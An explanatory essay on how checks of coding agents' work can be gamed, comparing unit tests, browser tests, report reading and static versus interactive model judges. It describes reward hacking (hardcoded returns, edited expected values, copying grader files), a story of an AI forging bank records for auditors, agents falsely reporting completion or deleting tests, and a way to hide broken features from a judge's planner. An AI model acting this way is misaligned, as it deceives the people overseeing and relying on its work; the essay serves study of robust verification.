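# Tamper resistance and measurement distance in checking the work of coding agents

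## Where a check reads an agent's work

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that edits files, runs commands and tests its own code over many steps. Given a task in ordinary words, it works on a real software project until it judges the task done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for one such agent, describes a loop in which the agent searches and reads files for context, edits them, runs tests to verify its work, and repeats, sometimes for dozens of actions. According to the manual, the agent can work on the project's files and run any command its user could type at the terminal. This access makes the agent useful, but it also lets the agent edit the tests and the settings that control them, which often sit in the same folder as the code.

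Software companies ran short of human checkers well before agents arrived. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing at Google, Bender asks the reader to imagine trying out every feature of Google Search by hand, in every language and country and on every device. Google turned instead to automated tests, small pieces of code that each set up a situation, call part of the program with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. Agents make the shortage worse because they produce code faster than anyone reads it. Oversight then "collapses onto a single surface", the automated test suite, according to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Some companies have embraced this. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which people may review the agent's changes but don't have to, and in which human testing capacity became the bottleneck. McCarthy's AI team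 at the software company StrongDM forbids humans to review the code at all, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026).

Automatic checks are also used earlier, when a coding agent is trained. Developers run the model on many tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and for coding it usually comes from running tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen language models, explains how it makes such tasks. The team takes a real change that fixed a reported problem in a public project, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the project to its broken state. It confirms that the tests fail on the broken project and pass on the repaired one. The agent then gets the description of the problem, and the tests give its attempt a pass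 or a fail. *CodeMidas* (2026), another training method, also takes its reward directly from running tests, without a learned judge.

When a check wrongly passes a deployed agent's work, it lets one broken feature through to a customer. In training, a wrong pass reinforces whatever behaviour produced it, and the model carries that behaviour into later tasks. The Qwen Team calls every verifier a proxy for what the human intended, and how good a proxy it is may depend on where it reads the work.

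### An invoice export, read at five points

Suppose a small firm bills its customers through a web application and asks an agent to add an export. The bookkeeper should be able to pick a month, press a button and get a file listing that month's invoices and their total. The agent writes a function that collects the invoices and adds them up, connects the function to the web service (the program on the server that answers requests), and adds a button to the page.

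The nearest place to check a total of invoice amounts is inside the function that computes it. The agent might write an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false, requiring the total to equal the sum of the listed amounts. The assertion reads both values from memory moments after the code computes them, so it will still pass if half the invoices are missing.

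A unit test calls the function from outside with invented data, say invoices of €100, €250 and €75, and reads the total it returns, which should be €425. Often a stand-in replaces the real database, and whoever writes the test decides how the stand-in behaves. In *Larger Testing*, another chapter from Google, Graves warns that this person may misunderstand how the real database behaves. When one agent writes the function, the stand-in and the test, the same misunderstanding can go into all three, and the test will then pass despite the error. The assertion and the unit test are both internal assertions, meaning checks on a value inside the program.

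A tester can also start the application with a test database and send it the same request that the button would send. The application returns a status code and the contents of the file. The login check and the database query now lie between the function and the response that the tester reads. The tester can therefore catch a function that the agent forgot to connect to anything, or a query that drops invoices dated the 31st if the test database contains such an invoice.

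In a browser session, a script opens a real browser, logs in as the bookkeeper, picks March, presses the button and opens the downloaded file. Playwright's *Best Practices*, the guide to a tool for writing such scripts, recommends testing what users see on the page and avoiding details they never see, such as function names. This check catches a missing button, or a page that requests February when the bookkeeper picked March. The direct call to the service would have missed both. The browser session is an end-to-end test, which runs the whole program through its outer interface and checks only the output. Many teams test at the service instead because browser tests are slow and break easily.

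The check furthest from the agent's work uses the firm's accounts. The bookkeeper loads the exported file into the accounting program and compares the month's total with the books, which are based on bank statements and on entries that the web application never handled. If the file comes to €48,210 and the books to €47,960, the export may be counting a cancelled invoice of €250, or the export may be correct and the bookkeeper may have posted something late.

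This last check also differs from the others in its test oracle, which is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour is correct for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of determining this. The unit test's oracle is the figure 425, which the writer of the test typed in, while the comparison with the accounts uses a set of books with its own history. The choice of oracle is separate from the choice of where a check reads, so somebody could compare the function's return value directly with the books and get much of the benefit without opening a browser.

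### Measurement distance

Measurement distance is the number of causal steps between the code an agent writes and the point where a check reads the result. The term is not established, and this is a working definition. In the invoice chain, the code computes a total (one step), the function returns it (two), the service sends a response (three), the browser saves the response as a file on the bookkeeper's disk (four), and the accounting program imports the file (five).

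These distances depend on how the work is divided into steps. Someone else might split the service's work into three steps and get a distance of seven. The order of the checks would stay the same, which is enough to compare checks on the same piece of work. Comparing a distance of three in a web application with a distance of three in an operating system would mean little.

Testers use two ideas similar to distance. Scope, in Bender's chapter, is how much code a test validates. It often grows with distance, but not always. A test of a date picker validates one small component on a page, but may need a whole browser to run. Fidelity, in Graves's chapter, is how closely a test reflects the real behaviour of the system. Fidelity is closer to distance than scope is, but the two can still differ. An assertion left on in the live product runs in the most faithful environment possible, but reads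 at a distance of one.

A check made further from the code is usually closer to what the user wants. The firm's bookkeeper wants a file that agrees with the books, rather than a function that returns 425. Anthropic makes a similar point about an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists. Some of what the firm wants, though, is visible only closer to the code. The next programmer should be able to understand the export code, and the export should not copy customers' bank details into a log file. A check made through a browser session would miss both kinds of problem.

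### Four ways to pass without doing the work

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. Researchers who build tests for coding agents have drawn up several lists of how this happens, each with different categories. For the invoice export, these lists can be reduced to four things the agent could do.

The agent could fit the code to the known tests. In a crude version, the code returns 425 whenever it receives the three test invoices. McCarthy's agents, given narrow tests, started writing functions that just returned "true". Milder versions can happen without any intent to cheat, when the agent patches the function until each visible case passes and the resulting code handles few others.

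An agent could alter the grader, which is the program, model or person that turns observations into a verdict. The simplest way is to change the expected value in a unit test to whatever the function returns. *FrogNano* (2026), which sorts coding agents' tricks into numbered types, also counts changing which tests run or how an assertion behaves as altering the grader, for instance through the test runner's configuration.

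An agent could alter what the grader reads without changing the grader itself. It might put a file it made itself in the folder where the browser script looks for the download, or post entries in the accounts until the totals match. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as a system subverting several measurements to make a failure look like a success. The paper's examples include forcing unit tests to pass, so the term also covers some of what is described above as altering the grader. Separating the two exactly requires a formal model of the agent and its reward.

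The agent could also take the answer from somewhere it shouldn't. If the billing application is open source and its maintainers have already published an export, the agent can download it. Unlike in the other cases, the export works and the bookkeeper has no complaint. But training then rewards finding other people's solutions, and the score misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of what the agent can write. The bookkeeper does have a complaint if the agent instead copies the expected output from the grader's own files, which is another way of taking the answer from the wrong place.

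Measurement distance is most likely to help against code fitted to the tests. An agent can fool the unit test with one line, but to fool the comparison with the accounts it needs a working button, a file in the right format and the right total for a month of real invoices. By then it has more or less built the export. But an agent that knows the comparison will always use last March can store last March's file and return it.

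Distance does not by itself protect against an altered grader, because a browser script in the project folder is as easy to edit as the unit test beside it. It may still add some protection incidentally. Graves notes that a unit test typically runs in the same process as the code it checks, so the agent's code can reach into memory and change what the test does, whereas larger tests often run in a separate process. But a team could run a nearer check in a separate process too. Borrowed code passes at every distance because it is correct. In the remaining case, where the agent alters what the grader reads, distance might help or hurt.

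### Distance, secrecy and isolation

Secrecy and isolation are easy to mistake for distance. A check is secret if the agent cannot see it while working; a secret test is called a held-out test. A check is isolated if the agent cannot change it. Distance, secrecy and isolation can vary separately, as some versions of the invoice checks show.

| Check on the export | Reads | Can the agent see it? | Can the agent change it? |
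|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test in the project folder | Return value | Yes | Yes |
| Unit test that only a separate server holds and runs | Return value | No | No |
| Browser script in the project folder | Downloaded file | Yes | Yes |
| Published browser script that a separate server runs from its own copy | Downloaded file | Yes | No |
| Browser script that outside testers keep to themselves | Downloaded file | No | No |

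An agent that has never seen the tests may still be able to overwrite the file that holds their result, so keeping the tests secret does not by itself isolate the check from the agent.

In practice, people tend to change three things at once: how far from the code a check measures behaviour, whether the agent can see the check, and whether the agent can edit it. McCarthy complains that an agent can rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match the code, or rewrite the code to pass the test trivially. StrongDM's remedy is the "scenario", an end-to-end story about a user, often stored outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, likens this to hiring an outside team of testers. The remedy is sensible, but it changes all three things, so if scenarios turn out harder to game than unit tests, any of the three could be the reason. *SpecBench* mixes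 the changes to a lesser degree, with visible tests that try features one at a time and held-out tests that combine them. Zeng and colleagues at least build the three as separate parts. Their graders measure behaviour almost entirely through the program's outer interface, use test cases that are mostly hidden from the agent, and run in a separate container where the agent's code has no permission to write the reward.

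So the claim under test has to be narrow: with secrecy and isolation held fixed, a check that reads further from the code has more tamper resistance, meaning that it is harder for the agent to pass without doing the intended work. The reason to believe this is the same as for the accounts, which is that each further step is one more thing the agent has to fake correctly.

The main counterargument is that a longer chain gives an agent more places to interfere. The unit test depends on the function and the test file. The browser session depends on the same kinds of things, plus a database, a server's settings, a browser and a download folder, and an agent with a terminal may be able to write to all of them. Roger and colleagues give an extreme example in a story that GPT-4 wrote as test data. An AI with an impossible profit target plans to convince its overseers that it has met the target by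 forging a copy of the bank's website, sending the auditor a deceptive email that leads to it, and inventing a network of transaction records. The story ends before the audit, but the auditor would read the company's bank balance, which is about as far from the AI's work as a check could be. That distance gives the AI more to forge and more places to do it.

Which side is right for a given check depends largely on the trust boundary, the line between what the agent can write to and what the grader relies on. If the database, the browser and the download folder all sit inside the agent's sandbox, the isolated computing environment where it works, every step added to the chain gives the agent another opening to tamper. If the chain leaves the sandbox early and then runs on machines the agent cannot touch, the added steps make a result more work to fake and create far fewer openings. Real chains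 are seldom separated so completely, because even a browser running on somebody else's machine displays a page containing code that the agent wrote.

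## Judging the report, the source code or the running program

When a coding agent stops, it leaves a closing report on what it did, the source code it wrote, and a runnable program. The report takes the least effort to judge. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers often use it to decide what to accept or look into. Agents that pick up the work later rely on it too.

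The code is at the start of the causal chain described above, the program's behaviour is further along, and the agent's message is not on the chain. If the invoice export drops the invoices dated the 31st, the downloaded file will be wrong whatever the agent believes, but the message will change only if the agent notices the fault and mentions it. An agent could write the same message without having written any code, so a check that relies on the message alone has, in principle, no tamper resistance. How much that matters depends on how often the messages are wrong.

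### The agent's report

Zeng and colleagues measured this on their benchmark, in which an agent carries one project through a series of 5 to 15 large requests and a separate grader tests the result of each. They sampled 2,157 steps from nine models, with about 140 failed steps and 91 to 100 passed ones for each model. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the nine, read the agent's last messages in each step, without being told which model wrote them or how the step turned out, and chose one of four labels: the agent called the step complete and named no shortcoming, named a specific unresolved problem, blamed the time limit, or left no report. A second, independent labelling of 209 steps gave the same label 94.5% of the time.

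Agents called 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed steps complete without naming any gap. Such a clean report is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure. It lowers the chance that a step failed from 65%, the rate over all steps, to 57%. Some models' reports are more informative than others. A clean report from Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the chance of failure from 43% to 26%, while one from Grok 4.7 lowered it from 86% to 82%.

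An agent's admission of trouble is probably more reliable than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial work. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure. An admission also lets a user send the work back. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, agents named a specific problem in 26% of failed steps and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

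Many of the false claims of completion may be honest mistakes. Agents typically stop once the public tests or their own tests pass, and a test that an agent writes reflects its reading of the request. Suppose the bookkeeper wants the invoices that customers paid in March, but the agent takes "March's invoices" to mean those the firm sent out in March. The agent writes a function that filters by sending date, then a test that checks whether the function includes an invoice sent on 31 March and paid in April. The test passes. Ten more tests based on the same misreading would also pass, and so would a browser script, because moving a check further from the code doesn't help when the agent also decides what the right answer is.

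Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which this even led an agent to override the specification. The agent was building a mail server and had written a test with one command's arguments in the wrong order. It changed its code to match the test, although the standard that gave the right order was in its working folder. Where some runs passed a step that others failed, the difference was mostly that the passing runs had checked their work against something the agent hadn't made up. In one migration task, for example, two agents upgraded the same library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One agent compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other didn't make the comparison, and it failed. The original application helped because it was a better test oracle, which is a separate matter from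 distance.

Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same habit in ten coding agents working through chains of 20 requests on real open-source projects. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, so later work built on any mistakes the tests had missed. On average, they completed 95% of requests given one at a time but 51% of requests in a chain. When Gupta told the agents that a request had failed and allowed one round of repair, completion in chains rose to 59%.

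These studies test whether the work was correct. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether agents had done the work they reported. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review. In one scenario the agent audits the security of a billing service, and in another it vets 240 files of mathematical proofs. The agent is also asked to explain how it scoped the review. Every folder is small enough for the model to take in whole. The researchers counted a file as read if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line that occurs in no other file. They also planted one to four defects in each folder.

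In 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agents left at least one file unread 67.9% of the time, even by this lenient standard. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. In a further experiment on six of the models, the researchers made agents hand parts of the review to helper agents. The agents read more, but among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share of reports that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

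These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see. Smyth and colleagues built the folders to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The agents were also reviewing files rather than writing software.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research group Transluce, examined how often coding agents misled users in 8,600 real sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own programming. A model judge collected the agent's claims to the user, looked for evidence in the session record, and decided whether someone reading only the agent's prose would be misled. A second model then argued against each verdict marked as severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences,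 such as untested code going live. Zhang found severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one such session, the agent ticked off "Integration Tests Converted" after deleting a test that it had failed to convert.

The instructions for the judge include a milder case. A user complained that a menu link was missing from a page behind a login. The agent published the missing code and requested the page, but was redirected to the sign-in screen. It then listed the link under "Verified working". Transluce counts this as overselling, though not as severe. The agent had written the code for the link, so it had good reason to think the link was there, but it had not seen it on the page.

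Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from the same public collection by hand against the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Most of the difference from 1.8% probably comes from the threshold, because they counted any claim that went beyond the evidence, however harmless. Both figures can be right, and which one matters depends on how the reader uses the report. A developer who will run the program anyway can tolerate a few imprecise claims, but an agent that takes them as fact and builds on them may introduce errors.

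They also studied claims that agents took back after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated success. In one session, the user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit and its explanation sounded right, but only running the program showed that the fix didn't work.

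An automatic check can improve on the report alone by comparing it with the log of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same log and simply asked to look for unfaithful claims in the report. Such a detector can catch an agent that falsely claims to have run a test, but it is little help with the agent that misread "March's invoices", because that agent's code, test, log and report are all consistent.

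### The source code

A judge can ignore the agent's report and read the source code. This is a measurement at distance zero, since the judge reads the code before it runs. Programmers have reviewed each other's code this way for decades, and a model can do it in minutes.

Models don't seem to be very good at judging code. When Gupta asked coding agents whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Smyth and colleagues found a possible reason when they gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, and so had no error left to object to. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was written. The same could easily happen with familiar code.

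Developers can give the judge more structure. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a static judge, which grades web pages without operating them. The judge receives the user's request, the complete source code, several screenshots (including one of the page as a visitor first sees it and one of its full length) and a rubric, a checklist averaging about 26 items per task. More than a third of the items concern function, and the others cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. For each item, the judge looks for evidence in the code, compares it with the screenshots, explains its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10. It is told to keep partly built features out of the top scores and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

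On the invoice page, one item might require that pressing the button downloads the chosen month's invoices. The judge can see a button in the screenshot and find the code that runs when somebody presses it, but it has to infer from these whether the right file downloads.

The Qwen Team compared this judge with people on 671 tasks and eight models. The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.905, where 1 would mean the same order. But when comparing two pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time if there were no ties, so ties may explain part of the low agreement. The judge still seems far better at ranking models over hundreds of tasks than at choosing the better of two pages.

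This matters in training, where every attempt gets its own score. Random errors mostly average out over enough attempts, but training reinforces whatever takes advantage of a consistent error. With static judges, the error favored length. The Qwen Team reports that models learned to write more and more styling code and scripts, which inflated their scores. A likely reason is that a judge that can't press a page's buttons has to give credit for code that looks as if it would work, and a longer page has more of it. The judge's own instructions include the statement that "dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code".

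### The running program

The Qwen Team then built an interactive judge, which operates the page and observes what happens. It first loads the page and extracts the accessibility tree (the outline of buttons, fields and text that screen readers use), the state of the browser, and the keys that the page responds to. It also draws up a checklist of critical points and details. A model called the action planner then lists every action the judge will take, choosing from basic operations such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form or pressing a key. For the invoice export, the plan might be to log in, pick March and press the button.

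A server carries out the plan in a live browser using Playwright, a browser-scripting tool. It records the screen and, after every action, saves a screenshot, any changes to the page's structure and any error messages. A judge model then uses the source code and frames from the recording to score the page against the checklist.

The Qwen Team planned all the actions in advance because a model that decides on one action at a time costs more to run, and because one wrong action can disrupt the ones after it. The drawback is that the plan can't adapt to what appears on the screen, as a human tester would. If the page shows an unexpected confirmation box after the first click, the remaining clicks may land in the wrong place, and the judge may mark down a page that a person could have used without trouble.

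The team compared the judges by training models on scores from the interactive judge and from two static ones, called visual and hybrid. Training on the interactive judge led to higher test scores and kept output length stable, while models trained on the static judges padded their code. The team shows these results as curves and doesn't quantify the difference.

This is the most direct test so far of the claim that a check further from the code is harder to game. Nothing in the set-up suggests that the model could see or alter one judge more easily than another, so secrecy and isolation were probably similar for all of them. The main difference was that only one judge watched the page working. The result also fits the earlier explanation that a model can write extra code with almost no effort, but an interactive judge is unlikely to reward it much if it doesn't change what happens in the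 browser.

The comparison still comes from a single developer, covers only web pages, and doesn't isolate the effect of judging the running page. If the interactive judge also produced the test scores, the model that trained on it had an advantage from the start. The judge also reads the source code, so code could in principle influence it in ways unrelated to how the page behaves. The stable output length suggests that padding stopped raising scores, but a model can influence a judge in other ways. Yang and colleagues mention Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environments in which agents work. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. A comment in a web page's source code could have the same effect. Training against an interactive judge that never sees the code would show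 how much viewing the running page contributes by itself.

An agent could also mislead the interactive judge, because the planner chooses its actions from a description derived from the page, and the agent wrote the page. The agent could clearly label the parts that work and leave the broken ones out of the accessibility tree, and the planner might then never try them. The Qwen Team doesn't report anything like this, but it illustrates the general worry that a longer measurement chain gives the agent more places to interfere.

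The team also used the interactive judge to choose training data. An intermediate version of a Qwen model made four attempts at each task, the judge selected among them, and the team trained the model further on the selection. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark that relies on human evaluation, and from 1509 to 1545 on QwenWebBench, which is automated. QwenWebBench scores are Elo ratings, so a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

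The human evaluation is better evidence than QwenWebBench, which appears to use the same interactive judge, so a higher rating there partly reflects the model learning what this judge rates highly. Neither gain is much evidence about the effect of measurement distance, because the team reports no run in which a static judge, or chance, selected the training data. In another of the team's experiments, on writing whole software projects, training on examples that an evaluating agent had approved raised a model's score from 11.41 to 23.52. Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples raised it to 21.61, so the evaluator accounted for about 2 of the 12 points. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because the software examples came from a different model, which the team describes as a frontier one, and imitating it may have produced most of the gain. Even so, the judge may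 account for only part of the six-point gain on web pages.

The interactive judge's error rate on single pages is harder to estimate. The Qwen Team reports the static judge's agreement with people, but for the interactive judge it reports only how much the results vary when it repeats part of the process. On 300 tasks, the standard deviation stayed below 12 Elo points, and the widest gap between repeated runs was about 30. Just rescoring the same recordings moved one model's rating by 26 points. This variation is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, though the gain of 36 points looks less impressive beside it. Low variation also doesn't show that the judge is accurate, since a judge that overlooks the same broken button every time would do very well on this test. A page-by-page comparison with human testers, run by somebody other than the developer, would give much better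 evidence of accuracy.

The experiments on whole software projects check accuracy outside web pages. The Qwen Team collected up to four attempts at each of 104 tasks in which a model builds a project from a written description. An evaluating agent scored the attempts, and the team compared its scores with the results of each project's original test suite. Evaluators that only read the code approved work that looked plausible but was wrong. When the team told them to run tests, they mostly tested individual functions and could still give good marks to a project that didn't work as a whole, for example because its parts couldn't load one another.

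The team then changed the instructions to require end-to-end checks. The evaluator picked the best attempt 63.9% of the time, up from 57.9%, and its ranking of the attempts matched the test suites' ranking somewhat better. This is weak evidence for judging the running program. The average quality lost through wrong picks hardly changed, and results from a closely related evaluator varied by about ten points when the team repeated its runs. The attempts also came from models that nobody had trained to score well with this evaluator, so the experiment tests the evaluator on ordinary mistakes more than on gaming.

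Letting evaluators run the project also led some of them to fix its bugs before scoring it, and then give it marks for working. This problem doesn't arise when an evaluator only reads the code.

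## How faults reach, or fail to reach, visible output

Running a program reveals only the faults that affect its output. A run may never reach the faulty code, or later code may happen to correct the wrong value it produces. Software testers had studied this problem for decades before coding agents appeared, and their results give some idea of what a check misses when it measures further from the code.

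### The chance of catching a fault

Voas and Miller explain in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* that a fault makes a program fail only if three things happen: an input makes the program execute the fault, the fault corrupts the program's state (the values of its variables at that moment), and the corruption survives until the output. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) describes a way to estimate the probability of each step for any part of a program. The name stands for propagation, infection and execution, which are the three steps in reverse order.

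Catching the fault takes one thing more, because someone or something has to recognise the output as wrong. Molina, Aguirre and Gorla (2025), in *State Field Coverage*, point out that testing depends on the quality of the oracle as well as on the inputs, and propose a metric for that quality. The chance that one run catches a given fault is then a product of four terms:

P(catch) = P(E) × P(C | E) × P(A | E, C) × P(R | E, C, A)

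E means that the run executes the fault, C that the fault corrupts the state, A that the corruption reaches the point the check reads, and R that the check detects it. The vertical bar means "given that". Moving a check further out mainly affects A, because the corruption must pass through more code to reach it.

Voas and Miller estimate the first three terms by experiment. For execution, they add a print command at one line of the program and count how many random inputs trigger it. For corruption, they make a small change to the line, called a mutation, and count how often the program's state then differs from the original's. If 345 of 1,000 executions differ, the estimate is 0.345. For arrival, they stop the program just after the line, put a random value into a variable, let the program continue, and count how often the output changes.

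Suppose the invoice export rounds each discount down to a whole cent when it should round to the nearest cent. A fifth of months contain one discounted invoice. The fault changes the discount on half of these invoices, which makes the month's total one cent too high. The exported file gives the total to the nearest ten cents, so a one-cent error changes the file only one time in ten. A tester who knows the correct figures could check either the exact total inside the program or the rounded total in the file.

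| | Exact total inside the program | Total in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Run executes the fault | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fault corrupts the state | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corruption arrives at the check | 1 | 0.1 |
| Check recognises it | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of catching the fault per run | 10% | 1% |
| Independent runs for a 95% chance | 29 | 299 |

The last row follows from the one above it. If each run catches the fault with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 29 runs for p = 0.1 and at 299 runs for p = 0.01. If each run uses one month of real invoices, that requires about two and a half years of records in the first case and twenty-five in the second. The formula assumes the runs are independent, so running the same month 299 times counts as only one run.

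The internal check does so well only because it is in the right place. It misses any fault that doesn't affect the total it reads, while the check on the file has at least some chance of catching any fault whose effects can reach the file. Faults can also be easier to recognize farther from their source. A bookkeeper, for example, has a fair idea of what March's total should be, but probably no idea what an intermediate variable should contain.

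### Errors that disappear on the way

Testers call it failed error propagation when a fault corrupts a program's state but the corruption never reaches the check. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*. One line of a program should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3, and the next line takes the remainder after dividing by 4. If the number is 5, the faulty line gives 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3. If the number is 4, it gives 12 instead of 6, which leave remainders of 0 and 2, so the fault is visible.

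The error disappears because taking a remainder discards information. Voas and Miller measure this with the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, and report that faults tend to stay hidden where many inputs lead to few outputs. Adding up invoices has the same effect, since many different lists add up to €48,210. They advise making each part of a program expose more of its internal state, even though programmers usually try to hide it. For the export, that could mean returning the list of invoices along with the total.

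Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, tested the link with information loss directly. They ran 7.14 million test cases on 30 programs containing mutations, and on average the error failed to propagate to the output in one test in ten. They calculated five measures based on conditional entropy, which is roughly how uncertain someone who sees the output remains about the state that led to it. Two of the five had a rank correlation of nearly 0.95 with how often errors failed to propagate.

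Mutations may not behave like programmers' real mistakes, so Jahangirova and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes from six Java projects. For each bug, they generated up to about 1,000 inputs that execute the faulty lines, ran both the broken and the repaired code, and compared the variables at matching points. They did this first for single methods (Java functions), the level at which unit tests work.

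In 258,372 runs with real bugs, there were no cases of failed error propagation, where an error gets lost inside the method before it can be seen outside. The fault had a visible effect outside the method in 54% of runs and had corrupted nothing in the rest. When mutations replaced the real bugs, the error got lost in 3.7% of runs. Many of the real fixes directly changed what the method returned, which left no room for an error to disappear.

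Then they tested a whole program, the Closure Compiler, which shortens JavaScript files. Of 528 runs that executed a bug, 424 changed the output file and 60, or 11.4%, corrupted the program's state without changing the file. So when a bug corrupted the state, the output file changed about 88% of the time. If the discount example used 0.88 instead of 0.1, the check on the file would need 33 runs, only slightly more than the 29 for the internal check.

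The rate varied widely between bugs. For 18 of the 22 that ran, no error disappeared, while for one of the other four, the error disappeared in 8 runs and reached the output in 5. A single bug accounts for 41 of the 60 lost errors, so another program could easily give a very different figure. Earlier studies, which used varying definitions and mostly artificial faults, reported rates from 7.4% to 78%. Defects4J also contains only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so bugs that are hard to notice are probably scarce in it.

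A more serious problem arose earlier, when inputs failed to trigger the bugs. Jahangirova and colleagues tested 132 Closure Compiler bugs by running the program on thousands of JavaScript files from popular projects, but the files triggered only 22. The other 110 never ran, so no check could have caught them, wherever it was placed. For this program, more varied inputs would have helped much more than placing the check closer to the fault.

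For the invoice chain, these results suggest that a unit test that checks the function's return value catches almost every fault that an assertion inside the function would catch. Tests start to miss more faults when they check output further along the chain, and Jahangirova and colleagues recommend that people who test a whole system also check its intermediate steps.

### Which values to check

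Checking intermediate steps takes extra work because someone has to determine the right value for each one. In *Better Testing Through Oracle Selection* (2011), Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl measured how much this work improves testing. They took four aircraft systems made by Rockwell Collins, two that manage cockpit displays and two that guide flight. They planted up to 200 mutations in each, ran 1,000 random tests and compared an oracle that read only the outputs with one that also read every internal variable.

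With few tests, reading everything found between 4% and 27% more faults, depending on the system. By 1,000 tests, the gain was below 10% in all four systems. This is what the formula predicts, since a check that catches a fault in only a small share of runs is more likely to catch it when there are more runs. In one system, reading everything raised the number of values to check from 2 to 79, and many of the added variables revealed no further faults.

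Staats and colleagues also worked out how best to spend a fixed budget, assuming that a test that reads every variable costs as much as three that read only outputs. With enough money for 900 output-only tests, the best plan for one of the display systems was to run 410 tests that read 80% of the internal variables. For the other, it was to spend everything on output-only tests. Swapping the plans would have lost about 6% of the faults in one system and 11% in the other. The best plans were opposite even though both systems came from the same company and did the same kind of job, so a general rule about how far out to check seems unlikely to work well.

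*Automated Oracle Data Selection Support*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, later presented a method for choosing the few internal variables worth reading. The method plants mutations, records which variables each one disturbs, and picks a small set of variables that would together reveal as many mutations as possible. They tested it on the same four systems and on two parts of a drug infusion pump. They compared it with reading the outputs first and then adding internal variables at random.

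The benefit depended heavily on the type of test. With tests designed to exercise each decision in the code, checking the chosen variables typically found up to 50% more faults. Random tests gave smaller gains. With tests based on the system's requirements, the gain was close to zero, and on one system the method often did worse than reading the outputs.

Staats and colleagues had suggested that this happens because a test aimed at one decision in the code can be very short and stop before the decision has affected any output. A requirement describes how outputs should respond to inputs, so a test of it has to carry an effect through to the output. Similarly, a browser script that presses the export button for an arbitrary month may well miss the rounding mistake, but one that uses a month chosen so that a single cent changes the rounded total will catch it every time.

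Gay and colleagues also ask whether a fault that never reaches the output is really a fault. They answer that such faults usually do show up under some circumstances, which matters in a drug pump. It can matter in an export too. The bookkeeper has no use for the discovery of a missing cent that the file doesn't show, but the next programmer may change the file to show exact totals.

### How far a change reaches

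*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) measured a related kind of distance on a far larger scale. It covered a month of Google's automated testing, with more than 500,000 code changes and 5.5 million tests. Packages in Google's code need other packages in order to build, and the researchers counted the smallest number of these dependencies between a changed file and each test that relied on it. The largest count was 43.

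One study examined which tests switched between passing and failing when the code changed. It excluded unreliable tests and cases where several changes could have been responsible. Practically all the remaining tests that switched were within ten dependencies of the change. In a simulation, running only the tests within that distance would have saved 42% of the computing resources, and a limit of six would have saved 55%. Neither limit would have missed a breakage.

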